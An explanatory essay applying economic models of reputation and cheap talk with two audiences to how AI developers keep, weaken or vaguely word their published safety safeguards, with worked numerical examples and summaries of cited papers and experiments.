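# Economic models of reputation when audiences want opposite things, and what they predict for AI developers' safety conduct

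## How a reputation can make a firm keep its promises

In economics, a firm's reputation is what an audience believes about the firm's hidden characteristics, based on its past conduct. The audience uses this belief to predict what the firm will do next. Economists began studying reputation because many promises are not enforceable in court. A restaurant cannot easily sign a contract to cook with care, and a manufacturer can save money on parts that buyers never inspect. Firms often keep such promises anyway, and the theory of reputation explains when doing so is profitable.

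An AI developer, a company that builds AI models and sells access to them, may publish a safeguard, such as a rule that its model refuses to help write malicious software or a commitment to test each new model before release. In every period the developer decides whether to keep the safeguard or to weaken or remove it. Keeping it costs money, since testing takes staff and delays sales. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the leading laboratories write their own voluntary commitments, judge their own compliance and revise the texts unilaterally. The prospect of losing business may therefore be the main thing that holds a developer to its word.

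The safety-seeking audience consists of customers, staff, officials and investors who fear an accident and reward the developer for keeping its restrictions. The permissive audience consists of other customers, officials and investors, who reward the developer for removing restrictions. The standard theory includes only one audience, and it is easiest to follow with the safety-seeking one.

### What a breach costs

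In the standard model, a long-lived firm sells to a succession of short-lived customers. The firm cares about its income over many periods. Each customer buys once and cares only about that purchase, but knows what the firm did in the past.

Suppose that customers' trust brings the developer r each period, that keeping the safeguard costs c, and that a breach ends trust for good. A developer that always keeps its word earns r − c in every period. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the developer puts on next period's income relative to this period's. The income from keeping the promise is therefore worth (r − c) + δ(r − c) + δ²(r − c) and so on, which sums to (r − c)/(1 − δ). A developer that loosens the safeguard pockets the whole of r once and earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the promise is at least as good when (r − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ r, and this rearranges to

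c ≤ δr.

With r = 10, c = 2 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9, so the developer keeps its promise. Keeping the safeguard is worth 80 to it, and breaching is worth 10. At these values of r and δ, it would keep the safeguard at any cost up to 9. At a cost of 2, it would do so even if δ fell to 0.2. A firm can have a low δ without having short-sighted managers. It also has good reason to discount the future heavily if it may run out of cash or if a rival may soon make its product worthless.

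*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) is the classic statement of this reasoning. In their account, a firm keeps a promise when its price is far enough above its recoverable costs that breaking the promise would lose it more in future profits than it would gain. Price competition can therefore weaken the incentive to keep promises. If rivals pushed r down from 10 to 2.2, δr would be 1.98 and the developer would loosen the safeguard, even though its customers cared about it as much as before.

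The inequality shows that promise-keeping can be an equilibrium, meaning a set of plans from which no player gains by departing alone, but mutual distrust is an equilibrium too. If customers never trust the developer whatever it does, the developer has no reason to pay c, and the customers are right not to trust it. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) gives the example of a firm that chooses high or low effort while customers choose an expensive or a cheap product. The firm earns 2 per period when it chooses high effort and customers buy the expensive product, and 1 when it chooses low effort and they buy the cheap one. Once δ reaches one half, every average profit between 1 and 2 is possible in some equilibrium.

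### What customers believe about the firm

Economists closed much of this gap by supposing that customers are unsure what type of firm they face. A firm's type is a fixed feature that only the firm knows. Customers think the firm is probably an ordinary type, which weighs gains against losses, but they see a small chance that it is a commitment type, which always acts in one way whatever it gains or loses. The commitment type that matters most here is the Stackelberg type, which always does what the ordinary firm would most like to bind itself to do. In the example, it always keeps the safeguard. A developer that could bind itself to do this would have its customers' trust in every period and earn 10 − 2 = 8, its Stackelberg payoff.

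Customers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. When they see the developer keep the safeguard, their new belief that it is the Stackelberg type equals their previous belief divided by the probability they had given to its keeping the safeguard. The less likely they thought this was, the more their belief rises.

Suppose customers start with a 1% belief that the developer is the Stackelberg type, which always keeps the safeguard, and trust the developer whenever they think the chance of its keeping the safeguard is above one half. Suppose also that the developer keeps it every time. In a period of distrust, customers thought the chance of this was one half or less, so their belief in the Stackelberg type at least doubles. A 1% belief can double only six times before it would pass 100%, so there can be at most six periods of distrust. In each of them the developer pays 2 and earns nothing,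 and in every other period it earns 8. Even if all six come at the start, its average income per period, with later periods discounted, is about 7.4 when δ is 0.99 and about 7.9 when δ is 0.999.

An ordinary developer can always choose to behave like this, so no equilibrium can give it less than this behavior would earn. Fudenberg and Levine (1989) show in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that if customers give any positive probability to the Stackelberg type, a sufficiently patient firm earns nearly its Stackelberg payoff in every equilibrium. The initial probability can be tiny, though a smaller one requires a more patient firm. In the example, δ = 0.9 comfortably satisfied c ≤ δr, but the guarantee at that value is only about 3.3. Wolitzky (2024) adds in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* that customers only have to come to expect the committed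 type's conduct, and need never conclude that the firm is that type.

The 1989 argument assumes that customers see what the firm does. Often they see only the results, as when diners judge a kitchen's effort by the meal. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, showed that the guarantee still holds if customers can statistically distinguish one course of conduct from another by its results. In Mailath's version, suppose high effort produces a good meal 90% of the time and low effort 50%. If customers are certain that the restaurant is not the committed type, its best equilibrium payoff is 1.75, because they must sometimes punish it for bad luck. If they see a small chance that it is the committed type, a patient restaurant can count on nearly 2.

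These results are strong, but their conditions matter for AI developers. They set a minimum for the firm's profit and imply less about its conduct. When customers see only noisy signs of that conduct, a firm with a very good reputation can profit from occasionally breaking a promise, because customers will attribute one bad outcome to chance. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed that under such conditions customers eventually learn the firm's type and the reputation wears away. One remedy Wolitzky describes is a small chance in each period that the firm's type changes, as it might under new management, which gives customers a reason to keep watching.

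The guarantee can fail when the customer is also long-lived, because a patient customer may suspect that the firm will change its behaviour once it is trusted. Many AI developers sell to large companies and governments, which are repeat buyers. The guarantee also depends on the relationship lasting. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that when a relationship may end for good before a reputation has formed, a patient player can count on the Stackelberg payoff only under particular conditions.

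A published safeguard is a statement of intent, and the closest model is in *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei 2022). Each period, the firm learns its costs, announces what it intends to do, and then acts. Customers see the current announcement and a record of whether the firm kept its word before. An honest type keeps its word whenever it can, while an opportunistic type is free to break it. A patient firm of either type can earn nearly as much as it would by binding itself, provided that any action may sometimes be impossible and that the firm usually knows in advance which ones will be.

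In one example, delivering high quality to trusting customers earns the firm 1 when costs are low and loses it 1 when costs are high, and the two cases are equally likely. A firm that always delivers high quality therefore earns zero on average, while one that promises it only when costs are low, and admits when it won't deliver it, earns one half. A reputation for honesty is worth more to the firm than a reputation for always acting the same way. For an AI developer, though, a reputation for honesty is only a reason to do what it says it will do. A developer that publishes a weaker safeguard and then follows it keeps a perfect record, so only its customers' dislike of the weaker safeguard would deter it.

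### The argument that the market rewards safe AI developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), drawing on the economics of product safety. If a developer knows how safe its systems are, and customers can find out before buying or from later accidents, customers will refuse unsafe systems or pay less for them. Unsafe releases also damage the developer's reputation and expose it to lawsuits and regulation. A developer that plans far enough ahead and deals repeatedly with "customers, regulators, and other stakeholders that incentivize safety" should therefore count the benefits of safety as its own. In the example's notation, δ is high and r is large, so the developer keeps its safeguards.

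Askell and colleagues doubted that this would be enough. Customers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex model, many of the harms fall on people who never bought it, and a race to be first gives developers more to lose by being cautious. Suppose that, in the worked example, customers have only some chance of discovering a breach in the period when it happens. Loosening for one period saves 2 and puts at risk future income worth 72 today, so it is profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below 1 in 36. A large r can make up for quite poor information, but not for harms that customers never trace to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about AI harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to attribute.

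Papers disagree about how much customers can see. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) holds that the everyday safety and reliability of consumer AI products are fairly transparent, because benchmarks of false answers are widely available and reviewers document faults in generated code. It also notes that firms may take less care when a whole industry shares one reputation, presumably because one firm's accident also hurts its careful rivals. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that the market rewards speed and user engagement, and that investment in responsible AI often earns no corresponding return, even from investors who say they value it. Both can be right, because customers can notice false answers when they use a product but generally cannot tell whether its developer skipped a test for rare misuse.

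Several groups have since modelled users' trust formally. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) argued that discerning users are vital to effective regulation. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) added commentators who can investigate developers and whose reputations improve when they judge a system's safety correctly. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) is closer to reputation theory because its users and developers interact repeatedly, and it treats trust as checking less often. Some users adopt a system and never check it, some never adopt, and others check at a cost and stop using a system that proves unsafe.

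In one of their simulations, adoption is worth 4 per round to the developer, safety costs 0.5, the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1, and a relationship lasts ten rounds. If the user checks, an unsafe developer makes one sale and loses the customer, so it averages 0.39 per round, while a safe developer earns 3.5. If the user never checks, the unsafe developer earns 3.9, more than a safe one. When the cost of checking was low, the simulated developers all became safe, although the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. At a cost of 1, users abandoned the technology and developers stayed unsafe.

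Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI requires both penalties larger than the cost of safety and users who are able to check now and then. Their low-cost simulation suggests that the threat of losing customers can by itself provide much of the incentive for safety, so long as enough users keep checking. They chose the simulation's numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from any market.

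A newer model, in Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), considers one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In one example, a travel agency's reputation suffers because its chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. Such firms will pay for a safer language model, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety even though Tsoy assumes that it suffers no direct loss of reputation. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees return only part of the benefit of its investment. Tsoy considers only smaller errors that further training can reduce, and not catastrophic risks.

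### One audience, or several

Tsoy also assumes that further investment in safety never makes the model less useful, so no buyer has a reason to prefer the less safe version. In Bashir and colleagues' model, all users do better with a safe system, and in Fudenberg and Levine's, all customers have the same preferences. The inequality c ≤ δr also depends on shared preferences, because a developer that breaks its promise loses all of r only if everyone who pays it dislikes the breach. If a permissive audience would pay more once the safeguard was removed, the loss would be smaller, or there might be none.

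An audience is divided when its members want different things. A developer's restrictions please those who want safety and annoy those who want fewer restrictions, so whatever the developer does will count against it with someone. Economists have also studied audiences that are united but suspicious. Their members might all want a safeguard that is strict where the danger is real and absent where it is not, but they cannot tell whether the developer chose its safeguard by honest judgment or out of bias. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky 2024) presents a well-known case in which all motorists want the right repair, but an honest mechanic hesitates to replace an engine that needs replacing because dishonest mechanics always replace engines.

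A developer may be criticized for a safeguard it had good reason to choose, whether its audience is suspicious or divided, so the two situations can look alike from outside. If a suspicious audience could learn the developer's type, an honest developer could do what it judged best. But a divided audience could still disagree about what to reward, even if it knew everything about the developer.

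## When a second audience makes public statements more credible

A developer can be more credible when its listeners want opposite things. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed this for cheap talk, the kind of statement that deserves the least trust. The speaker can make it without giving anything up, nobody can check it and it binds nobody. A developer's assurance that it means to keep a safeguard is often close to cheap talk. A customer who hears it has to ask whether a developer with the opposite intention would have said the same.

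### One fact and two listeners

In the model, a sender knows which of two states is true, and two receivers, Q and R, do not. Each receiver chooses between two actions, one that suits her in state 1 and one that suits her in state 2, and the other receiver's choice does not affect her. The sender's income is the sum of what it gets from each receiver. The sender gains v₁ when Q acts correctly rather than wrongly in state 1, and v₂ when she does so in state 2. The corresponding amounts for R are w₁ and w₂. If an amount is negative, the sender would rather that receiver chose wrongly in that state.

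Suppose an AI developer has already decided whether to keep a safeguard for the coming year (state 1) or drop it (state 2). The safety-seeking audience, Q, wants to buy only if the safeguard stays, and the permissive audience, R, only if it goes. The developer earns 3 from an audience that buys and is suited by the real plan, and 1 from an audience that buys by mistake and soon cancels. If the safeguard stays, Q's correct action is to buy, so v₁ = 3. If it goes, Q's correct action is not to buy, and the developer gives up the 1 it could have earned by deceiving Q, so v₂ = −1. For R the values are reversed, so w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 3.

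The sender can be honest with Q in private only if v₁ and v₂ are both at least zero, and with R only if w₁ and w₂ are. Neither condition holds here. To earn the 1, a developer that plans to drop the safeguard would still tell Q that it was staying, so Q hears the same assurance whatever the truth and learns nothing from it. The same goes for R. A developer therefore gains nothing by privately assuring one audience that it is strict and the other that it is permissive, even if neither conversation leaks. Customers who understand its motives ignore these assurances.

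Now suppose the developer makes one statement that both audiences hear. If it plans to keep the safeguard, it earns 3 by saying so, because Q buys, and 1 by lying, because R buys. If it plans to drop the safeguard, it earns 3 from R by saying so and 1 from Q by lying. The developer therefore tells the truth in both cases. In general, public statements can be honest when v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ are both at least zero, and here both sums are 2.

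These conditions explain why honesty in both private conversations implies honesty in public. If all four numbers are at least zero, so are the sums. The reverse fails because a sum can be positive when one of its parts is negative. (Talk can always fail as well. If the receivers ignore everything the sender says, it has no reason to say anything informative, and they are right to ignore it.)

### The five cases

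Farrell and Gibbons sort the possibilities into five cases. The numbers here are illustrations.

| Case | v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Sums | Honest in private with | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | both | yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | Q only | yes |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | neither | yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, 1 | −2, 2 | Q only | no |
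| No communication | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 6, −2 | neither | no |

The safeguard example is a case of mutual discipline. Farrell and Gibbons give two others. A firm wants bond raters to think it profitable, so that it can borrow cheaply, and wants its union to think it poor, so that wage demands stay low. Neither would believe what the firm told them privately. But because the firm is tempted to overstate its profits to the raters and understate them to the union, a public statement about its profits may be credible. A politician who wants everyone's vote is in the same position with liberal and conservative constituents.

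A sender cannot communicate credibly when both audiences tempt it to tell the same lie. For example, a developer whose customers and investors all want to hear that it is strict cannot make itself believed by addressing them together.

In one-sided discipline, the sender wants Q to know the truth more than it wants to mislead R. A developer might want the partner that will install a new safety method to know whether it works, and might prefer that a rival get this wrong. If informing the partner matters more to the developer, the rival can trust what the developer tells them both.

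A second audience can also make statements less credible, an effect called subversion. Suppose a developer would tell government testers honestly whether its model has a serious flaw, because it wants their help. If it had to tell its customers at the same time, admitting a flaw would gain it 1 from the testers' help and lose it 3 with customers. It would therefore deny having a flaw whether or not there was one, and neither audience would learn anything. Farrell and Gibbons mention letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less frank if the subject will read them, and summit meetings, which might become mere posturing if every word were public.

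In this model, a sender who would be honest with only one audience in private may lose credibility in public, but a sender who would be honest with both in private can also be honest in public. That result depends on there being only two states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, gave the sender three possible types and found cases in which the sender can convey information in private but no public statement is credible. Complete honesty with each receiver in private would still make honesty possible in public, because the incentives add up. Partial honesty may not, because the sender may be willing to reveal one distinction between types to Q and a different one to R.

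### How evenly matched the audiences must be

Mutual discipline requires the developer to value a suitable customer more than a deceived one. Suppose instead that a customer is worth the same to the developer whether or not the product suits her, with Q bringing in a and R bringing in b. Then v = (a, −a) and w = (−b, b), and honesty in public requires both a ≥ b and b ≥ a, so a = b. Otherwise the developer claims to be the type preferred by the audience that brings in more money.

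With the original numbers, public honesty survives over a wider range of values. If the safety-seeking audience's value is multiplied by k, so that v = (3k, −k), developers stay honest in public as long as k is between one third and 3. At k = 4, a developer that plans to drop the safeguard would earn 3 by admitting it and 4 by deceiving the safety-seeking audience. All developers would then claim to be strict, so the claim would carry no information.

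Foster (2020), in *Strategic Symbolic Politics*, works out this condition for politicians whose true loyalties are hidden. One example is Bill Clinton's public criticism of the recording artist Sister Souljah at a Rainbow Coalition event in 1992. Because it angered Jesse Jackson's followers, it could reassure centrists. Such a gesture hurts a politician only because pleasing one group alienates the other. Foster's model requires that a group's support be of limited use for purposes the group opposes, and that neither group be much stronger than the other. It also implies that private signals to one group are not credible unless sending them would hurt a politician who is not on its side.

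A very weak group can be hurt by becoming moderately stronger. While it is very weak, every politician claims to side with its opponents, so the opponents cannot tell which politicians really support them. If the group becomes moderately stronger, some politicians side with it openly, and its opponents learn whom to support. By the same reasoning, growth in a small permissive market could make strict AI developers easier to identify, because the others would no longer have a reason to pretend to be strict.

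### When it pays to be vague

A sender may not want to make an honest public statement even if it would be credible. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate this with a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each employee would stay if she knew she was getting it and leave if she knew she was not. If the boss tells them, one leaves, but if he says nothing and each thinks her chances are good enough, both stay.

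Whether silence works depends on what the audiences would do without information. Suppose each of the developer's audiences gains 3 from a suitable product and loses 1 from an unsuitable one. The safety-seeking audience buys if it thinks the chance that the safeguard will stay is above 25%, and the permissive audience buys if it thinks that chance is below 75%. If both put it at 50%, both buy. A developer that says nothing definite then earns 3 + 1 = 4, compared with 3 for telling the truth and 1 for lying. Farrell and Gibbons call such a situation "incoherent" because the audiences hold the same belief, yet one acts as if the safeguard will stay and the other as if it will be removed. Both are rational and differ only in which mistake they most want to avoid.

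The vagueness leaves both audiences worse off. At a 50% belief, each gains 1 on average by buying without knowing the truth, and would gain 1.5 if the developer told it. Receivers in this model always do at least as well with an honest statement, so both audiences benefit from clarity even when they agree on nothing else.

If both audiences thought it 90% likely that the safeguard would stay, the permissive audience would not buy without more information. A developer that planned to drop the safeguard would earn 1 by staying vague and 3 by announcing its plan. It could also point out that it would have no reason to say this if it were untrue. Farrell and Gibbons argue that this should be persuasive, so they expect informative talk when silence would not keep both audiences. When silence would keep both, they expect that the sender may refuse to speak in public but still be willing to make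 meaningless statements in private.

This predicts that a developer will word its safety commitments vaguely as long as the safety-seeking and permissive audiences both give it the benefit of the doubt. Much of the published wording is vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve AI companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development, which makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to judge whether it kept its word.

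Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this discretion may be practical while the technology is so uncertain. Vague wording is therefore weak evidence that a developer is trying to keep the support of two audiences, since a cautious developer with one audience might use the same wording. A better test would be whether the wording becomes plainer once one audience has given up on the developer, as the model predicts.

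### Testing the theory in a laboratory

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested all five cases on 48 Princeton students. In each round, a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then sent the message "Heads" or "Tails", truthfully or not. The receivers chose an action and everyone saw the outcome. Students first played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 rounds in groups of three, in which both receivers got the same message. The computer reshuffled groups and roles every round, which prevented anyone from building a reputation. Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games, so the experiment could measure the effect of adding a second receiver.

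A sender whose message carries no information tells the truth about half the time, and a receiver who ignores the message still acts in line with it about half the time. In the table below, the figure before each slash is for receiver 1 and the figure after it is for receiver 2.

| Case | Sender truthful in private | Sender truthful in public | Receivers who acted on the public message |
|---|---|---|---|
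| Full communication | 97% / 96% | 100% | 98% / 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% / 72% | 92% | 97% / 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% / 63% | 94% | 95% / 92% |
| Subversion | 97% / 72% | 80% | 22% / 69% |
| No communication | 72% / 63% | 56% | 55% / 70% |

Mutual discipline raised the senders' rate of truth-telling from about half in private to 94% in public. Across the games, the senders' behavior changed as the theory predicts in all ten comparisons, and the receivers' did in eight.

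Both exceptions were on the receiving side, and one matters for AI developers. In one-sided discipline, receiver 1's presence kept the sender honest, so receiver 2 could safely have believed the message. Only 17% of the students in that position did, compared with 56% when there was no other listener. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these students considered only their own conflict with the sender and overlooked receiver 1's effect on the sender's honesty. An audience that knows a developer would like to mislead it may likewise disbelieve a reliable public statement.

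The theory was also wrong about the subversion game, where it predicted that senders would stop being informative. Instead, they told the truth 80% of the time, and receiver 1 mostly acted against the message. Receivers in some games also trusted senders too much in private. Mistakes became rarer with practice, most quickly in the games that were hardest to reason about.

Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, also found in a separate experiment that public talk disciplines the sender, but much less than the theory predicts. Both experiments probably made the reasoning easier than it is in a real market. Battaglini and Makarov's students could see what the sender stood to gain from each listener, but a safety-seeking customer would have to guess how much an AI developer earns from permissive customers.

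### Mixing public and private statements

Developers can usually speak both publicly and privately, for example by publishing reports and briefing officials and large customers. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, studied this combination in a richer model, where the fact the sender knows can be any number from 0 to 1 and each receiver can choose any action.

Suppose the number is the danger of a new AI model and the action is how much precaution an audience takes. The developer wants precaution to equal danger. Each audience's bias is how far it would overshoot (if positive) or undershoot (if negative) that level. The developer is tempted to understate the danger to an audience that overshoots. In the main example, where every danger level is equally likely and losses grow with the square of the error, private statements convey no information to an audience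 whose bias is 1/4 or more in either direction. In public, the developer behaves as if it faced a single audience with the average of the two biases.

With biases of 1/2 and −1/2, private talk is therefore worthless, but public talk can be fully honest. If the developer tells the truth, each audience's response is 0.5 away from what the developer wants, and the squared errors add up to a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If it understates the danger by 0.1, the errors become 0.4 and 0.6 and the loss rises to 0.52. With biases of 0 and 1/2, the average is 1/4 and public talk fails, so the developer does better by telling the like-minded audience everything in private. Public statements work better when audiences are polarized and their biases roughly cancel out, and private ones work better when the biases lean heavily one way on average.

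Combining public and private statements can work better than using either alone. For example, with biases of 0 and 1/4, the developer can announce publicly whether the danger is above or below about 0.73. If it is above, the developer also tells the like-minded audience the exact figure in private. The developer's expected loss is then 0.129, against 0.135 for the best purely public arrangement and 0.146 for the best purely private one. The public announcement helps because it stops the developer from telling one audience that the danger is high and the other that it is low.

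An AI developer would be doing something similar if it published whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and gave government testers, the like-minded audience, the details only when it had. However, this works only if the developer tells the testers nothing more about models below the threshold, even though both sides would like to talk. If it told the testers everything in every case, only the biased audience would have any use for the public announcement, and that audience would again be unable to trust it.

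Whether private or public talk works better also depends on whether the listeners must jointly approve something. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) models a chairperson who investigates a project, proposes it and needs a certain number of votes. In private she would always send each voter the message most likely to win his vote, so he learns nothing from it beyond the fact that she proposed the project. Public talk is never worse for her, and in the paper's main example it is strictly better only when two voters each share some of her interests but conflict with each other.

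### What the model leaves out

Farrell and Gibbons assume that the fact being communicated is settled before anyone speaks. This assumption fits findings about a model's dangers better than promises, because a developer that truthfully says it plans to keep a safeguard can change its plan next month, after the safety-seeking audience has paid.

The argument also applies only to cheap talk, meaning statements that do not directly affect the speaker's payoff. Farrell and Gibbons exclude a firm's choice of accounting method, which both the stock market and the tax authorities see, because the tax bill depends directly on the profits the firm reports. Published AI safety frameworks are becoming less like cheap talk. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a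 violation. Such a penalty gives the developer a reason to keep its word regardless of who else is listening, but it may also give it a reason to promise less.

The game is also played only once, and Farrell and Gibbons deliberately set aside reputation. The developer has no future customers to lose, so only the other audience's reaction to the same statement keeps it honest. A real developer faces both audiences year after year, and if its actions are visible to them, they can compare what it said with what it did.

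## When each audience sees only part of what the firm does

How well the two audiences can make that comparison depends on how much of the developer's conduct each sees. A safety-seeking customer may study the safeguards on a public chatbot and know nothing about the terms on which the same developer supplies a government agency. *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2013) models a firm in this position. In the model, concern for reputation can help the firm but not hurt it if both audiences see everything it does. The reverse holds if each audience sees only the conduct directed at it. The abstract of the journal version (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2014) repeats both results but adds the qualification that the gain holds "in the long run".

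### Two types, three policies

Suppose that in every period an AI developer offers a public chatbot and also supplies a model under private contracts. For each product, it sets a policy on requests for code that exploits software flaws. Under the strict policy the product refuses all such requests, under the permissive policy it answers them all, and under the compromise it answers only those from verified security professionals.

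The developer is one of two types. A strict type can run the strict policy at no cost, perhaps because its staff want it and its testing tools suit it, and a permissive type can run the permissive policy at no cost. Either type pays c to run the compromise on one product and C to run the policy that suits the other type, where C is at least as large as c. Both types weigh gains against losses, so neither is a commitment type. Neither is simply the good type, because news that the developer is strict pleases one audience and disappoints the other.

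Each audience cares about both products and pays for each in advance. It pays 1 for a product if it expects its preferred policy, m if it expects the compromise, and nothing if it expects the opposite policy, where m is between 0 and 1. Bar-Isaac and Deb assume that it pays the full amount a product is worth to it, as customers would if many of them were bidding for a single unit.

A strict or permissive policy on one product therefore brings in a total of 1 from the two audiences, while a compromise brings in 2m. In the worked example, m = 0.8, c = 0.4, C = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, so a compromise on one product brings in revenue of 1.6 and costs 0.4.

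If there were only one period, the developer would have no reputation to protect and would run whichever policy costs it nothing. Let λ be the probability both audiences assign to the developer being the strict type. The safety-seeking audience would pay 2λ and the permissive audience 2(1 − λ), so the developer's income would be 2 whatever λ is. This is the benchmark for judging the effect of reputation.

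### When both audiences see everything

Under common observation, both audiences see the policies on both products. Suppose they expect a developer of either type to compromise on both. Each audience then pays 1.6, the two compromises cost 0.8, and the developer earns 3.2 − 0.8 = 2.4 per period. In general, it earns 4m − 2c.

A strict developer could save the 0.8 by switching both products to the strict policy, and it would lose nothing that period because the audiences have already paid. But both would see the switch and conclude that the developer was the strict type, because that is the type that gains most from switching. From then on the developer would have nothing left to prove, so it would run the strict policy for good. The safety-seeking audience would pay 2 and the permissive audience nothing. The developer would earn 2 instead of 2.4 in every later period, and at δ = 0.9 a loss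 of 0.4 in every later period is worth 3.6 today. That is more than the 0.8 it would save, so it keeps compromising. A permissive developer faces the same sum in reverse. In symbols, the saving 2c must be no larger than (4m − 2c − 2) × δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to

c ≤ δ(2m − 1).

The right-hand side is 0.54 in the example, and c is 0.4.

The condition can hold only if m is above one half, meaning that each audience values the compromise at more than the average of its best and worst outcomes. If the audiences valued it differently, their values would have to add up to more than 1. A compromise on an AI safeguard could easily fail this requirement. Customers who believe that exploit code written for verified professionals soon reaches criminals may value the compromise at close to zero, and then the sum would be too low even if the permissive audience valued it highly.

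Some worthwhile compromises also fail because the developer is not patient enough. At c = 0.57, compromising would earn the developer 2.06 per period, still more than 2, but by switching it would save 1.14 and lose future income worth only 0.54.

In this equilibrium, the developer does best when the audiences are unsure of its type. It earns 2.4 then, and 2 once they are sure, whichever type it turns out to be. In the standard model, the firm instead wants customers to be as confident as possible that it is the committed type. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014), in *What is a good reputation?*, argue more generally that with mixed audiences it is hard to say what a good reputation is, and that the return to reputation may rise and then fall.

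Catering means giving an audience the conduct it prefers, at a cost, in order to look like the type it prefers. When both audiences see everything the developer does, it gains nothing by catering to both with a strict chatbot and a permissive contract model. Each audience would pay 1 for the product it liked and nothing for the other, and one of the two policies would cost the developer 0.7, leaving 1.3. It could earn 2 by openly doing what it finds cheapest.

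That kind of openness, which economists call separating, is always an equilibrium under common observation. If the audiences expect each type to follow its own inclination, a developer that acts against its inclination makes a sacrifice and earns no more. Common observation therefore makes compromise possible but doesn't guarantee it. In every equilibrium the developer earns at least 2, so reputation never leaves it worse off on average.

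### When each audience sees only its own product

Under separate observation, the safety-seeking audience sees only the chatbot and the permissive audience sees only the contract model, though each audience cares about both products.

Compromise is no longer stable. Suppose again that everyone expects it, but a strict developer saves 0.4 by making its chatbot strict while keeping the compromise in its contracts. The safety-seeking audience concludes that the developer is the strict type and pays 2 instead of 1.6, while the permissive audience notices no change and still pays 1.6. The developer's income rises from 2.4 to 2 + 1.6 − 0.4 = 3.2, so every strict developer would make this change. After that, only a permissive developer could still be running the compromise on its chatbot. Since the compromise would then reveal its type, a permissive developer would do better to make the chatbot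 permissive and save the 0.4. The same reasoning applies to the contracts, with the types reversed.

This argument does not depend on the values of m, c and δ. Bar-Isaac and Deb also considered developers that choose randomly between policies, and found that compromise can then last only a limited number of periods. It disappears as the developer becomes very patient. Patience sustained good conduct in the standard model, but here a patient developer cares even more about the future payments it could win by impressing one audience.

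Catering to both audiences can last here, although the same policies could not under common observation. Each audience sees its favorite policy on its own product and correctly assumes that the developer does the opposite on the other, so neither is fooled. Each therefore pays 1, and the developer earns 2 − C = 1.3.

A strict developer in this position would like to stop catering to the permissive audience, but it earns more by continuing. Making its contract model strict would save 0.7 per period but lose the permissive audience's payment of 1. The safety-seeking audience would still pay only 1, because it cannot see the contract model and would go on assuming that it is permissive. Refusing to cater is therefore worth 1 in every later period, or 9 today. Catering is worth 1.3 in every later period, which comes to 11 today after subtracting the 0.7 it costs now. In general, catering to both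 audiences is an equilibrium when C ≤ δ.

Honest separation might seem to be the way out, since it would earn the developer 2. The difficulty is that a strict developer would exploit any audience that expected honesty. By running the permissive policy on the contract model once, at a cost of 0.7, it could persuade the permissive audience that it was the permissive type. It would then collect 2 per period from each audience instead of 2 from one, and the extra income is worth 18 today. Honesty is credible only when catering costs more than it could ever bring in:

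C ≥ 2δ/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9, C would have to be at least 18, or nine times what an honest developer earns in a period.

The exact threshold depends on the assumption that an audience certain of the developer's type never changes its mind, so a single act of catering deceives it forever. Bar-Isaac and Deb concede that a related implication, that a developer stops making any costly effort once its type is known, "may seem unappealing in practice". If the developer had to cater in every period to keep the permissive audience deceived, the condition would be C ≥ 2δ, or 1.8. C is 0.7 in the example, which is also too low, so the result doesn't depend on the assumption.

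The table lists every kind of equilibrium in the model. In each pair of policies, the chatbot's comes first.

| Equilibrium | Strict type | Permissive type | Income per period | Common observation | Separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest separation | strict, strict | permissive, permissive | 2 | always possible | C ≥ 2δ/(1 − δ) |
| Compromise on both | compromise, compromise | compromise, compromise | 4m − 2c | c ≤ δ(2m − 1) | never |
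| Catering to both | strict, permissive | strict, permissive | 2 − C | never | C ≤ δ |
| Compromise on one, catering on the other | compromise, permissive | compromise, permissive | strict type 2m + 1 − c − C; permissive type 2m + 1 − c | c + C ≤ δ(2m − 1) | never |
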